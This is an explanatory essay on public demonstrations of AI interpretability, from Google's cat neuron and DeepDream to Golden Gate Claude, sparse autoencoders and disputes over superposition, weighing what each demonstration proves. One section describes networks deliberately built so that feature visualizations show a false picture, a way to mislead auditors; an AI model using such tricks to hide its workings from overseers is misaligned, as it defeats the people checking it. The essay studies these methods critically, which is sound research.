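# Public demonstrations of AI interpretability and their effect on belief, funding and research

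## What interpretability demonstrations are and what they can show

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image recognisers. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic altered the inner workings of its chatbot Claude and let anyone talk to the altered version for 24 hours. *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) is a transcript in which a user challenged it to go ten replies without mentioning San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot agreed but lost two rounds. When the user tried once more and asked where it was, it described cargo ships, mist and "the iconic Golden Gate Bridge" to the west.

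A demonstration is a public presentation of an interpretability result, made for people outside the specialty to see or try. Examples include Anthropic's chatbot Golden Gate Claude, pictures computed from a network's neurons, and published diagrams of a model's reasoning. Anthropic labelled the chatbot "a research demonstration only" and said its goal was to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have". Whether the science behind a demonstration is sound is a separate question from whether the demonstration changed what people believe about AI, what funders pay for, or what researchers work on. The answers to both depend on exactly what the researchers found and altered.

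### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. The input, such as a sentence or a photograph, becomes a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The numbers from the last layer are the answer. In an image recogniser they might be scores for "cat" and "dog"; in a language model they are scores for every word or piece of a word that could come next.

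Developers do not set a model's weights by hand. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over an enormous number of examples, to produce better answers. Developers design this process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Anyone who runs the network can record all of them, but it is hard to know what they mean. The obvious place to start is a single neuron. Researchers can run many inputs through the network and note which ones give that neuron a high value. They can also compute an image that strongly activates the neuron, called a feature visualization. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.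 Sharkey and colleagues give this as one reason why single neurons are a poor unit for breaking a network into parts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), however, argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

Much recent work looks for features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, or a fixed pattern across many neurons, that researchers take to stand for a concept. They expect features to spread over many neurons mainly because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. With three neurons, for example, only three directions can be at right angles to one another, so a fourth concept has to overlap with at least one of the others. Measuring one feature then also picks up traces of the features it overlaps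 with, which specialists call interference.

Superposition can work if most concepts are absent from most inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest case, in which two features share a single number, with one stored as a positive value and the other as a negative one. Trying to recover each feature by only rescaling and shifting the number loses at least half the feature's variation, but also cutting values off at zero recovers nearly all of it, provided the two features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues also warn that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since features stored in directions at right angles to one another also produce them if those directions don't line up with the neurons.

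Researchers usually separate overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that the autoencoder's middle layer has many more units than the layer being analysed. Training penalises the autoencoder for using more than a few of these units at once. Researchers then look at the inputs on which each learned feature is active and give it a name, which is a guess at what the feature represents.

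To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property in advance, such as whether a sentence is in French, and trains a simple classifier to detect it from the model's activations. A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features said to carry out a particular computation.

### Steering in three numbers

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations, or altering them, while it runs. Suppose a layer has only three neurons, and on a sentence about pretzels their activations are (2, −1, 3). Suppose also that researchers have found a "bridge" feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. To measure how active the feature is, they take the dot product, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

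2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 0.4

The feature is barely active, as one would hope for pretzels. Now they add five times the bridge direction to the activations:

(2, −1, 3) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (5, 3, 3)

The dot product is now 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 5.4, five more than before. The later layers process (5, 3, 3) as usual, and the output shifts towards bridges.

In a crowded space, turning up the bridge feature also turns up features whose directions overlap with it. Suppose a "fog" feature has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose dot product with the bridge direction is 0.48. The change raises fog's activity from 1.8 to 4.2, although it was not aimed at fog.

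Real language models have thousands of numbers where this example has three, and a sparse autoencoder adds an offset and a cut-off to the dot product, but the operation is of the same kind. It doesn't change the model's weights, unlike fine-tuning, which trains the model further. It also differs from a hidden instruction to pretend to be a bridge. Anthropic stressed both contrasts and called its change "precise, surgical". The fog arithmetic is a reason to question how precise it is, because that depends on how much else overlaps with the chosen direction.

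### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Someone who has watched the chatbot lose its game could come away with any of three beliefs.

The most modest claim is that researchers found something in at least one case. Here it would be that Claude's activations contain a direction that brings the bridge into its replies when someone turns it up. One case is enough, but somebody has to verify it, and that usually takes an intervention. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that reads from intermediate activations the words a model is disposed to say. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before Claude answered "soccer", "Soccer" was at the top of the readout. This was only a correlation, because the pattern might have reflected a decision made elsewhere without affecting the answer.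 The researchers then replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, and Claude answered that it had been thinking of rugby. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes probes and visualizations as useful clues, and says that tests of a mechanism come from steering or from ablation, which means switching a component off.

A reliability claim goes further. It says that a method gives true results across cases, including cases nobody picked, so it needs a representative sample. Golden Gate Claude provided somewhat better evidence of this than a printed picture could, because visitors could type whatever they liked. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican and a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, and both answers mentioned the bridge. Visitors in effect took a rough sample of prompts, but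 they could not sample features, because Anthropic put only one on show out of the millions it had reported finding. If a team looks through a thousand features and publishes the ten clearest, the success rate among the other 990 could be almost anything.

Even a score from a proper sample can mislead without a baseline. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on sparse autoencoders whose feature directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that training found anything in the network.

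The most ambitious claim is that a method is useful, meaning that it does a practical job, such as making a model safer, better than the alternatives. Supporting this claim requires comparing the method with baselines, the simpler methods someone would otherwise use. When Shone and Dunlap tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search and usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Without the classifiers, the test would have shown that neurons detect harmful text, but not that an existing tool usually does it better. Researchers can also dispute the choice of baseline, as they have for steering, where *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all.

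The three claims do not always build on one another. A readout that misleads one time in five is not very reliable, but it may still be a good source of leads for an investigator who checks each one. A single publication can also contain several kinds of evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns activations into sentences. It presents case studies from a safety audit and reports that AI agents equipped with the method beat baselines on a benchmark in which the agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. A general reader is likely to remember the case studies, but the benchmark is stronger evidence that the method is useful.

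In its 2024 announcement, Anthropic moved within a page from describing the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration to making claims about safety. It wrote that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception, and that it believed the work could, with further research, help make models safer. It was fair to word this as a belief, but the bridge demonstration provides little evidence for it.

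### Witnesses, from the air pump to the product launch

One early and well-studied case of persuasion by demonstration is Robert Boyle's use of an air pump, which drew the air out of a glass vessel, to establish facts about air around 1660. The pump was expensive, leaked, and existed in only a handful of copies. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) describes how Boyle nevertheless multiplied his witnesses. He performed trials before audiences and named the respectable people present. He also published instructions so that others could repeat the trials, but this mostly failed, and after five or six years he had heard of only one or two other working pumps. Shapin argues that the most important method was "virtual witnessing", writing in such detail and with such lifelike engravings that readers could picture the trials and felt no need to see or repeat them.

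As safeguards, Boyle reported failed trials and leaks, and he left a visible gap on the page between his account of what happened and his interpretation of it. Witnesses could confirm the effect, but its cause remained open to argument. Similarly, thousands of visitors can confirm that a steered chatbot keeps bringing up a bridge, but their number does not strengthen the case that the feature "is" the model's concept of the bridge.

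Those visitors also could not repeat the experiment, because only Anthropic had access to that model's activations. The J-lens release of July 2026 was more open. Anthropic published code, and an interactive demonstration let outsiders try the method on models whose weights anyone can download.

*Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's (1985) book on Boyle's dispute with Thomas Hobbes, describes how the Royal Society also used Boyle's air pump to entertain important visitors, including the Danish ambassador in 1661 and the Duchess of Newcastle in 1667. When the Society was preparing for a visit by the King, Christopher Wren worried that a serious experiment would be too dull and a mere wonder too much like conjuring. He wanted something in between, "whose use and advantage is obvious without a lecture". An AI laboratory faces much the same choice when it decides which interpretability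 results to put online.

The sociologist Claude Rosental studied a modern demonstration at an investors' conference in Jerusalem in 2020, and published his account in *Tech Demo*, edited by Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023). A start-up showed a Wi-Fi box that detects movement. An actor playing an 80-year-old man walked to a sofa, sat down, stood up and fell over, and the screens showed an alert to his son and a call for an ambulance. Rosental notes that the demonstration, which took about three minutes, showed few of the product's features and used a simple story. One staged fall is evidence that the box can detect a fall, but not of how often it would miss a real one or call an ambulance when nobody had fallen.

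Rosental also found that investors used such shows to decide where to put money, journalists used them to get attractive pictures, and people talked and made contacts around the devices. He concludes that technology demonstrations serve as proof, persuasion and theatre, but also bring people together to do business. If the same is true of interpretability, a demonstration could affect funding by starting a conversation between a laboratory and a funder, even if it changed nobody's mind about the science.

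### From 2012 to 2026

In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google reported a neuron that responded to cat faces, in a network trained on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. In 2015 Google engineers released dreamlike pictures made by exaggerating whatever a network detected in an image. Chris Olah and colleagues published a gallery of feature visualizations in 2017 and made their case for circuits in 2020. Work on superposition in very small models followed in 2022, and in 2023 Anthropic researchers applied sparse autoencoders to a small language model. Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude in May 2024. In 2025 it published attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. Goodfire, another company in the field, later replicated the method to study how a model compares numbers. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind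 announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' sentence-writing method appeared in May 2026 and the J-lens in July. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had also shifted, from fully decomposing networks to safety work with an effect now or within 18 months.

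The evidence on how these demonstrations affected belief, funding and research is scattered and uneven. Researchers have tested several of the demonstrations, which bears on whether the claims were true. Press coverage shows what journalists told the public, but not what the public thought of it. Experiments on readers measure how far explanations and pictures sway people, using material the experimenters chose. Funding records and policy documents give dates, sums and stated reasons. Studies of the research literature can trace which topics and methods grew, but seldom why. The evidence on motives is mainly first-hand accounts from the researchers, who have a stake in the answer.

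## Images made from neurons, and experiments that tested them

Google's "cat neuron" came from an experiment in learning from unlabelled images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a nine-layer network on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. They then searched the network for neurons whose activations separated human faces, human bodies or cat faces from other images. They presented the paper at a conference in 2012.

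Their test for cats used 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 pictures of other things. For each neuron they tried 20 cut-off values, counted every picture above the cut-off as a cat, and kept the best score. The best neuron was right about 75% of the time, but answering "no cat" every time would have been right 64.8% of the time. Picking the best of many neurons also inflates the score, because some neuron will do well by luck. However, the best neuron in the same network before training reached only 66%, so most of the gain came from training. The test therefore shows that a network can develop a neuron that responds to cat faces without anyone labelling a cat. The neuron was still a poor detector, since it got about a quarter of the pictures wrong.

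The researchers also computed the image that would activate the neuron most strongly, and got a blurry cat's face. Someone who saw only that image would not know the error rate.

In June 2015, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, applied the same idea to networks trained on labelled photographs. Starting from noise, the engineers adjusted an image towards what a network classed as a banana or a dumbbell. The dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached. The engineers guessed that every dumbbell in the network's training pictures had an arm holding it, and suggested that visualization could help correct such mistakes.

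Their better-known method, DeepDream, starts from a photograph and doesn't aim at any particular object. The user picks a layer, and the program changes the photograph to increase the sum of the squares of that layer's activations. Squaring gives the neurons that are already most active the most influence over the changes. If part of a cloud slightly activates a bird neuron, the program makes it more bird-like, which activates the neuron more, and after enough rounds a bird appears in the sky. Google released the code in July 2015, and *Deepdream prototypes* (2015) used it to make animations by zooming in repeatedly and switching between layers. A DeepDream image depends on the original photograph, the subjects of the training pictures (mostly animals, in Google's main example) and the choice of layer, so it is poor evidence about any one neuron.

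### The recipe for a feature visualization

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) published cleaner pictures of individual neurons in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill. They used GoogLeNet (also known as Inception V1), an image recogniser trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Training a network means holding the pictures fixed and adjusting the weights. Feature visualization does the reverse. The weights stay fixed and a program adjusts the picture:

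1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the activation of the chosen neuron.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Go back to step 2. Olah and his co-authors did this 2,560 times per image.

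If an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a neuron's activation is 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient is (3, −2). With a step size of 0.1, the program raises the first pixel by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.2, which increases the activation by 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.3. In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the program has to recalculate it at every step.

On its own this doesn't work. The program finds images full of noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the neuron strongly but resemble nothing in a photograph. To get a recognisable picture, researchers have to add a constraint. One common type penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Instead of maximising the activation a(x) of an image x, the program maximises

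a(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ and λ sets how much that matters. With λ at zero the result is noise, and with λ very large it is a flat, featureless patch. Somebody has to choose a value in between, and a penalty strong enough to remove the noise also discourages real edges.

Another type of constraint requires the picture to keep activating the neuron when the picture is altered slightly. Before each step, the 2017 recipe shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. A third type uses a second model that has learned what natural images are like. This gives the most realistic results, but Olah and his co-authors warned that it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the second model.

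Researchers judged these constraints largely by how the results looked, so the images partly reflect their choices. The 2017 article recommends one setting because it gives "better visual quality" and another because the images "seem a lot better". If a visualization looks like a natural dog, that is partly because people tuned the method.

The number of pictures made for each neuron also matters. For one neuron, the basic method produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers then made several pictures that differed from one another. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

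The article acknowledged these limits and concluded that feature visualization would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself. Google's announcement the same day, *Feature Visualization* (2017), made the bolder claim that the team could now visualize what every neuron in the network "detects". The article's examples support the claim that the method works for some neurons, but nobody had tested the announcement's claim that it works reliably for all of them.

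In March 2019, Distill published *Activation Atlas*, by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues. They arranged activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and drew a feature visualization of each average. In the resulting large, zoomable picture, animal ears, food and buildings occupy different regions. Covering typical activations as well as extreme ones is an improvement, but every tile is still made by feature visualization.

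*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced Lucid, a free software library with notebooks that let anyone reproduce the paper's pictures with one click. Like the witnesses to Boyle's experiments, readers could confirm the result but still disagree about what it meant.

### Do the pictures help people predict a neuron?

If a picture explains a neuron, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed participants two photographs, one that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and one that did not, and asked which was which. (A unit here is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image.) Participants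 could consult nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine at the opposite extreme. The references were feature visualizations made with the 2017 method in some trials and ordinary photographs from ImageNet in others.

People chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and had not expected them to work better. Only ten people took part in this first experiment, but the gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72% with feature visualizations and 91% with photographs.

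Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test also used photographs. Borowski and colleagues defended this choice on the grounds that people want to understand how networks handle natural images. They also checked whether Distill had shown only its best pictures. People did slightly better on units that the 2017 article had singled out as easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against cherry-picking, although a test with ten participants could easily miss a modest effect.

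There was still a good argument for the synthetic images. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two activates a neuron. An image built from noise contains only what the program added to raise the activation, so it should show which feature is the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 online workers. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

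| What participants could consult | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mix of photographs and visualizations | 66–67% |

The visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. A simple rule, picking the copy in which the main object was less covered, scored 63% without any reference images. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. However, the patches all had the same size and shape, and a finer test might have revealed an advantage.

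Both studies used GoogLeNet, the network on which researchers had developed the method. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original task with nine networks, 767 randomly chosen units and more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped participants more than feature visualizations did for every network, and the newest networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

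The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. The two photographs people had to tell apart had previously come from the extremes of the unit's activations. Now the strongly activating one came from around the 99th percentile, still higher than nearly everything in the dataset. People's accuracy with feature visualizations fell close to chance, and reference photographs also became much less helpful. This is the most damaging result for the reliability claim, because activations are rarely that extreme. A person might learn from a visualization which image activates a unit most and still have little idea how the unit responds to an ordinary photograph.

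### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a visualization could be entirely wrong. They took a trained network with a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, and added a small circuit ending in a new unit, A. Part of the circuit is a classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a feature visualization. In simplified form, the new unit computes

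A = max(0, donut − kE) + max(0, feather − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph E is 1, so the donut term drops to zero and A equals the feather unit's activation. During feature visualization E is 0, the feather term drops out and A equals the donut unit's. The result is a unit that responds to feathers in every photograph and produces a picture of a donut. The trick works because feature visualization starts from noise, and its images are easy to tell from photographs at every step.

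The researchers did this to the whole last layer of the network and could make its units display any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

Few people have a reason to build such a network, although a company hiding something from an auditor might. For ordinary networks, a second experiment matters more. Geirhos and colleagues ran photographs and feature visualizations of the same class through an unmodified GoogLeNet and compared the activations in each layer. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to cat photographs as photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers concluded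 that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That seems too strong to me if it means the pictures show the wrong object. An image filled with cat parts and no background could produce unusual activations in the early layers and still correctly show that the last unit responds to cats.

Their third argument is mathematical. A perfect feature visualization shows where a neuron's response is highest and, if one also makes the opposite picture, where it is lowest. Suppose two neurons both reach 1 on the same strange cat image and 0 on the same blank one. Their visualizations would be identical, yet on a particular photograph the first might give 0.95 and the second 0.05. With only the visualizations to go on, no prediction has a better worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint, 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved this for neural networks in general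 and even for much simpler families of functions. Predictions for a trained network can be better than this worst case, and the 82% in Borowski and colleagues' game shows that they sometimes are.

Zimmermann and the senior researcher Wieland Brendel co-wrote all four studies, so the evidence is less independent than four papers from separate groups would be.

### Pictures that ignored the network

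Saliency maps are related images that highlight the parts of one photograph that supposedly mattered for the network's answer, rather than showing what a neuron responds to in general. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of making them. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and made a new map each time. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal.

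Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced the same maps however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Plain gradient maps and those from GradCAM, which highlights broader regions, did change. Two other methods were harder to judge because their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. A viewer could easily have missed the change. An edge detector, which traces outlines without a neural network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

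In a second test the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but it then does no better than guessing on new pictures. Some maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed part of this, reporting that the outcome depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed visibly from those it produced for a random network. The verdict on that method is therefore open, but it is undisputed that a convincing map can come from a network that has learned nothing.

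### Hypotheses, and what became of the method

Olah's group had answered such criticism before most of these experiments took place, saying that a visualization supplies a hypothesis that other evidence has to test. The dog-fur neuron was one example. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave a fuller one, with seven arguments that certain neurons detected curves, as the researchers believed. Feature visualization was the first. The researchers also looked at photographs that activated the neurons, tested them with artificial curves, and rotated images to see whether one neuron stopped responding as the next became active. They read the weights leading into the neurons, examined how later neurons used their output, and wrote a curve detector by hand that behaved much like the original.

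This is a good defence of the curve detectors, and Geirhos and colleagues largely agree with it. They recommend feature visualization for exploring and advise against using it to confirm anything. However, *Zoom In* calls a visualization plus a set of photographs "quite a strong argument" even without the other five, but in the patch experiment people who had both did no better than people who had only one. The defence depends most on whether researchers who start from visualizations arrive at good hypotheses sooner than those who start from photographs, and none of the experiments measured this.

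Researchers still make and test such pictures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) interprets parts of image networks from sets of example images, and checks its automatic measures of how clear those examples are through studies with people. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies Adebayo and colleagues' weight-scrambling test to its own saliency maps, which changed substantially, as they should if they depend on what the model has learned. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generates images for features from sparse autoencoders. Four people and two AI models rated pictures for 100 randomly chosen features without being told which method had made them, and preferred the new method to two older ones. Random selection and blind rating guard against cherry-picking. But the raters judged how clearly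 the pictures conveyed a shared concept, so a clear picture of a donut would score well even if the unit it came from responded to feathers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, defines the value of an explanation more strictly, as the share of predictions people get right with it minus the share they get right without it. By this measure, feature visualizations in the patch experiment would score 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07. Photographs provide the same small benefit without gradients, penalties or tuning.

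The claims that neurons for particular features exist held up well, especially where researchers had other evidence, as with the cat neuron and the curve detectors. Pictures turned out not to describe neurons reliably, though they give a rough idea of the inputs that activate a neuron most. Feature visualizations were more useful than no help, but in every comparison with ordinary photographs they were either equally useful or less useful.

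## One circuit diagram and the research programme that followed

In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, then colleagues at OpenAI, found a puzzling circuit in the image recogniser InceptionV1. *Zoom In*, the 2020 article in which Olah and colleagues presented their curve detectors, included a diagram of the circuit under the heading "Cars in Superposition". One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. Its signal spreads over several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, although you would expect it to feed another car neuron.

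The researchers already knew about polysemantic neurons. The diagram seemed to rule out one possible explanation for them, that the network had never learned to separate the concepts. It showed that the network had a pure car neuron and then mixed its signal with other things. Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", and called the phenomenon superposition. They believed that sharing neurons frees some for more important tasks. Sharing should do little harm, because few photographs contain both a car and a dog, so a later layer can still tell which is present.

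For this to work, a later layer has to recover the shared information. Suppose a car activates dog neurons 1, 3 and 4 but not 2, a combination that no dog produces. A later neuron with positive weights from 1, 3 and 4 and a negative weight from 2 would detect cars, even though the layer in between has no car neuron. *Zoom In* did not identify such a neuron. Its evidence for superposition in this circuit was mostly the diagram itself, far less than it gave for the curve detectors.

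The article's other famous example was neuron 4e:55, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues denied that it was detecting "some subtle shared feature", citing a feature visualization that showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Polysemantic neurons were a serious problem for reading circuits from a network's weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers might "unfold" a network so that each polysemantic neuron became several pure features. Three years later, researchers were attempting this with sparse autoencoders.

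### Five features in two numbers

The theory came in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Olah and others at Anthropic and Harvard. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. If x is the list of features, the network computes

h = Wx, followed by x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here h is the compressed version, each column of the matrix W is the direction assigned to one feature, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between directions, and two features don't interfere when their dot product is zero.

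Suppose there are five features and only two numbers to hold them. The network can point the five directions at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the dot products are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

An offset of −0.31 followed by ReLU turns these into 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0. The network has recovered the right feature, though at reduced strength. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, their dot products add up to

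0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50

After the same offset and ReLU, the output contains only feature 2, at 0.31. Feature 2 was absent from the input, which contained two other features.

Storing all five features works better when they rarely occur together. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 0.1%. A network that stored two features perfectly and ignored the other three would miss something in about 3% of inputs, so storing all five is better. If each feature appears in half the inputs, two or more appear together 81% of the time, and storing all five fails on most inputs. The tiny networks followed this pattern, keeping only the most important features when features were common and storing more when they were rare.

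The toy models show that training can produce superposition, and the mathematics explains when it helps the network. Neither finding depends on the example of cars and dogs. But the experimenters chose the number of features, their rarity and how little space the network had, so we can't infer from these models how much superposition there is in a large network trained on real data.

### The move to sparse autoencoders

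*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., October 2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer language model and extracted many interpretable features. But the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, as Cammarata recalls in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Also in 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used one language model to write explanations of neurons in another. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

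Those scores were a practical reason to look beyond neurons, and a great deal of work followed. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, now holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data, including a suite of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 3 models. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive Eric Ho, Sequoia Capital credited his company with "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". Some researchers doubted this direction. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, opens with a quotation from *Toy Models* and questions assumptions behind the effort to extract features.

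### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, says that he and Olah misread the circuit. It was the only one of its kind that they showed or that he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. More importantly, he says that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car, which would mean that the car was not stored there.

Cammarata's alternative is that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, rather than detecting dogs specifically. His team reached this conclusion by using AI agents to trace how signals moved through the circuit and to switch parts of it off. A car seen from the front activates the neurons for the same reason that a dog looking at the camera does, and the signal then continues into separate circuits for cars and for dogs. The neurons had looked like dog detectors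 because InceptionV1's training pictures include far more dogs than cars, so an image computed to excite one of these neurons tended to turn into a dog. The fullest press account of the experiments is 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*.

The team reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron too. They adjusted the visualization method to follow the activations of real photographs more closely and looked at what most suppressed the neuron. According to 高, V shapes activate it, including fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat, while round things suppress it. This is the kind of shared feature that *Zoom In* had ruled out. The new interpretation has more evidence than the old one, but V shapes are common, and a determined investigator can usually find some shape that two objects share. Cat legs, which also activated the neuron in 2020, fit the V-shape interpretation less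 obviously. A stronger test would be to draw new V shapes without cats, cars or flames and predict the neuron's response to each.

The claim about the car circuit is easier to refute. InceptionV1 is publicly available, and finding one later neuron that clearly decodes "car" from the supposed dog neurons would refute the claim.

Cammarata also blames the network's design. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions used broader categories. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars. He reports no neurons that responded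 to arbitrary mixtures of things at any size.

This is good evidence that image networks don't need superposition to work well, but a tidy new network isn't enough to establish what the old one was doing. To investigate that, Cammarata retrained the original design, which still produced messy late layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find as they developed. He reports that they were expanding into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

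In another experiment, as 高 describes it, Cammarata cut a layer that contains curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack in unrelated features when they run short of neurons, these ten should each have responded to a mixture of features. Instead, all ten were interpretable, and one had replaced ten curve detectors for different angles. This counts against a simple version of the superposition hypothesis. However, the toy models predict superposition mainly for rare features, and curves appear in nearly every photograph, though not at every point in it. Cutting a late layer, with neurons for particular objects, would have been a harder test.

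### Ninety per cent of what?

The figure that attracted most attention comes from a language model, Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this kind of model can have strongly positive or negative activations, so Cammarata counts each sign separately as a "pole". In a preliminary audit, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

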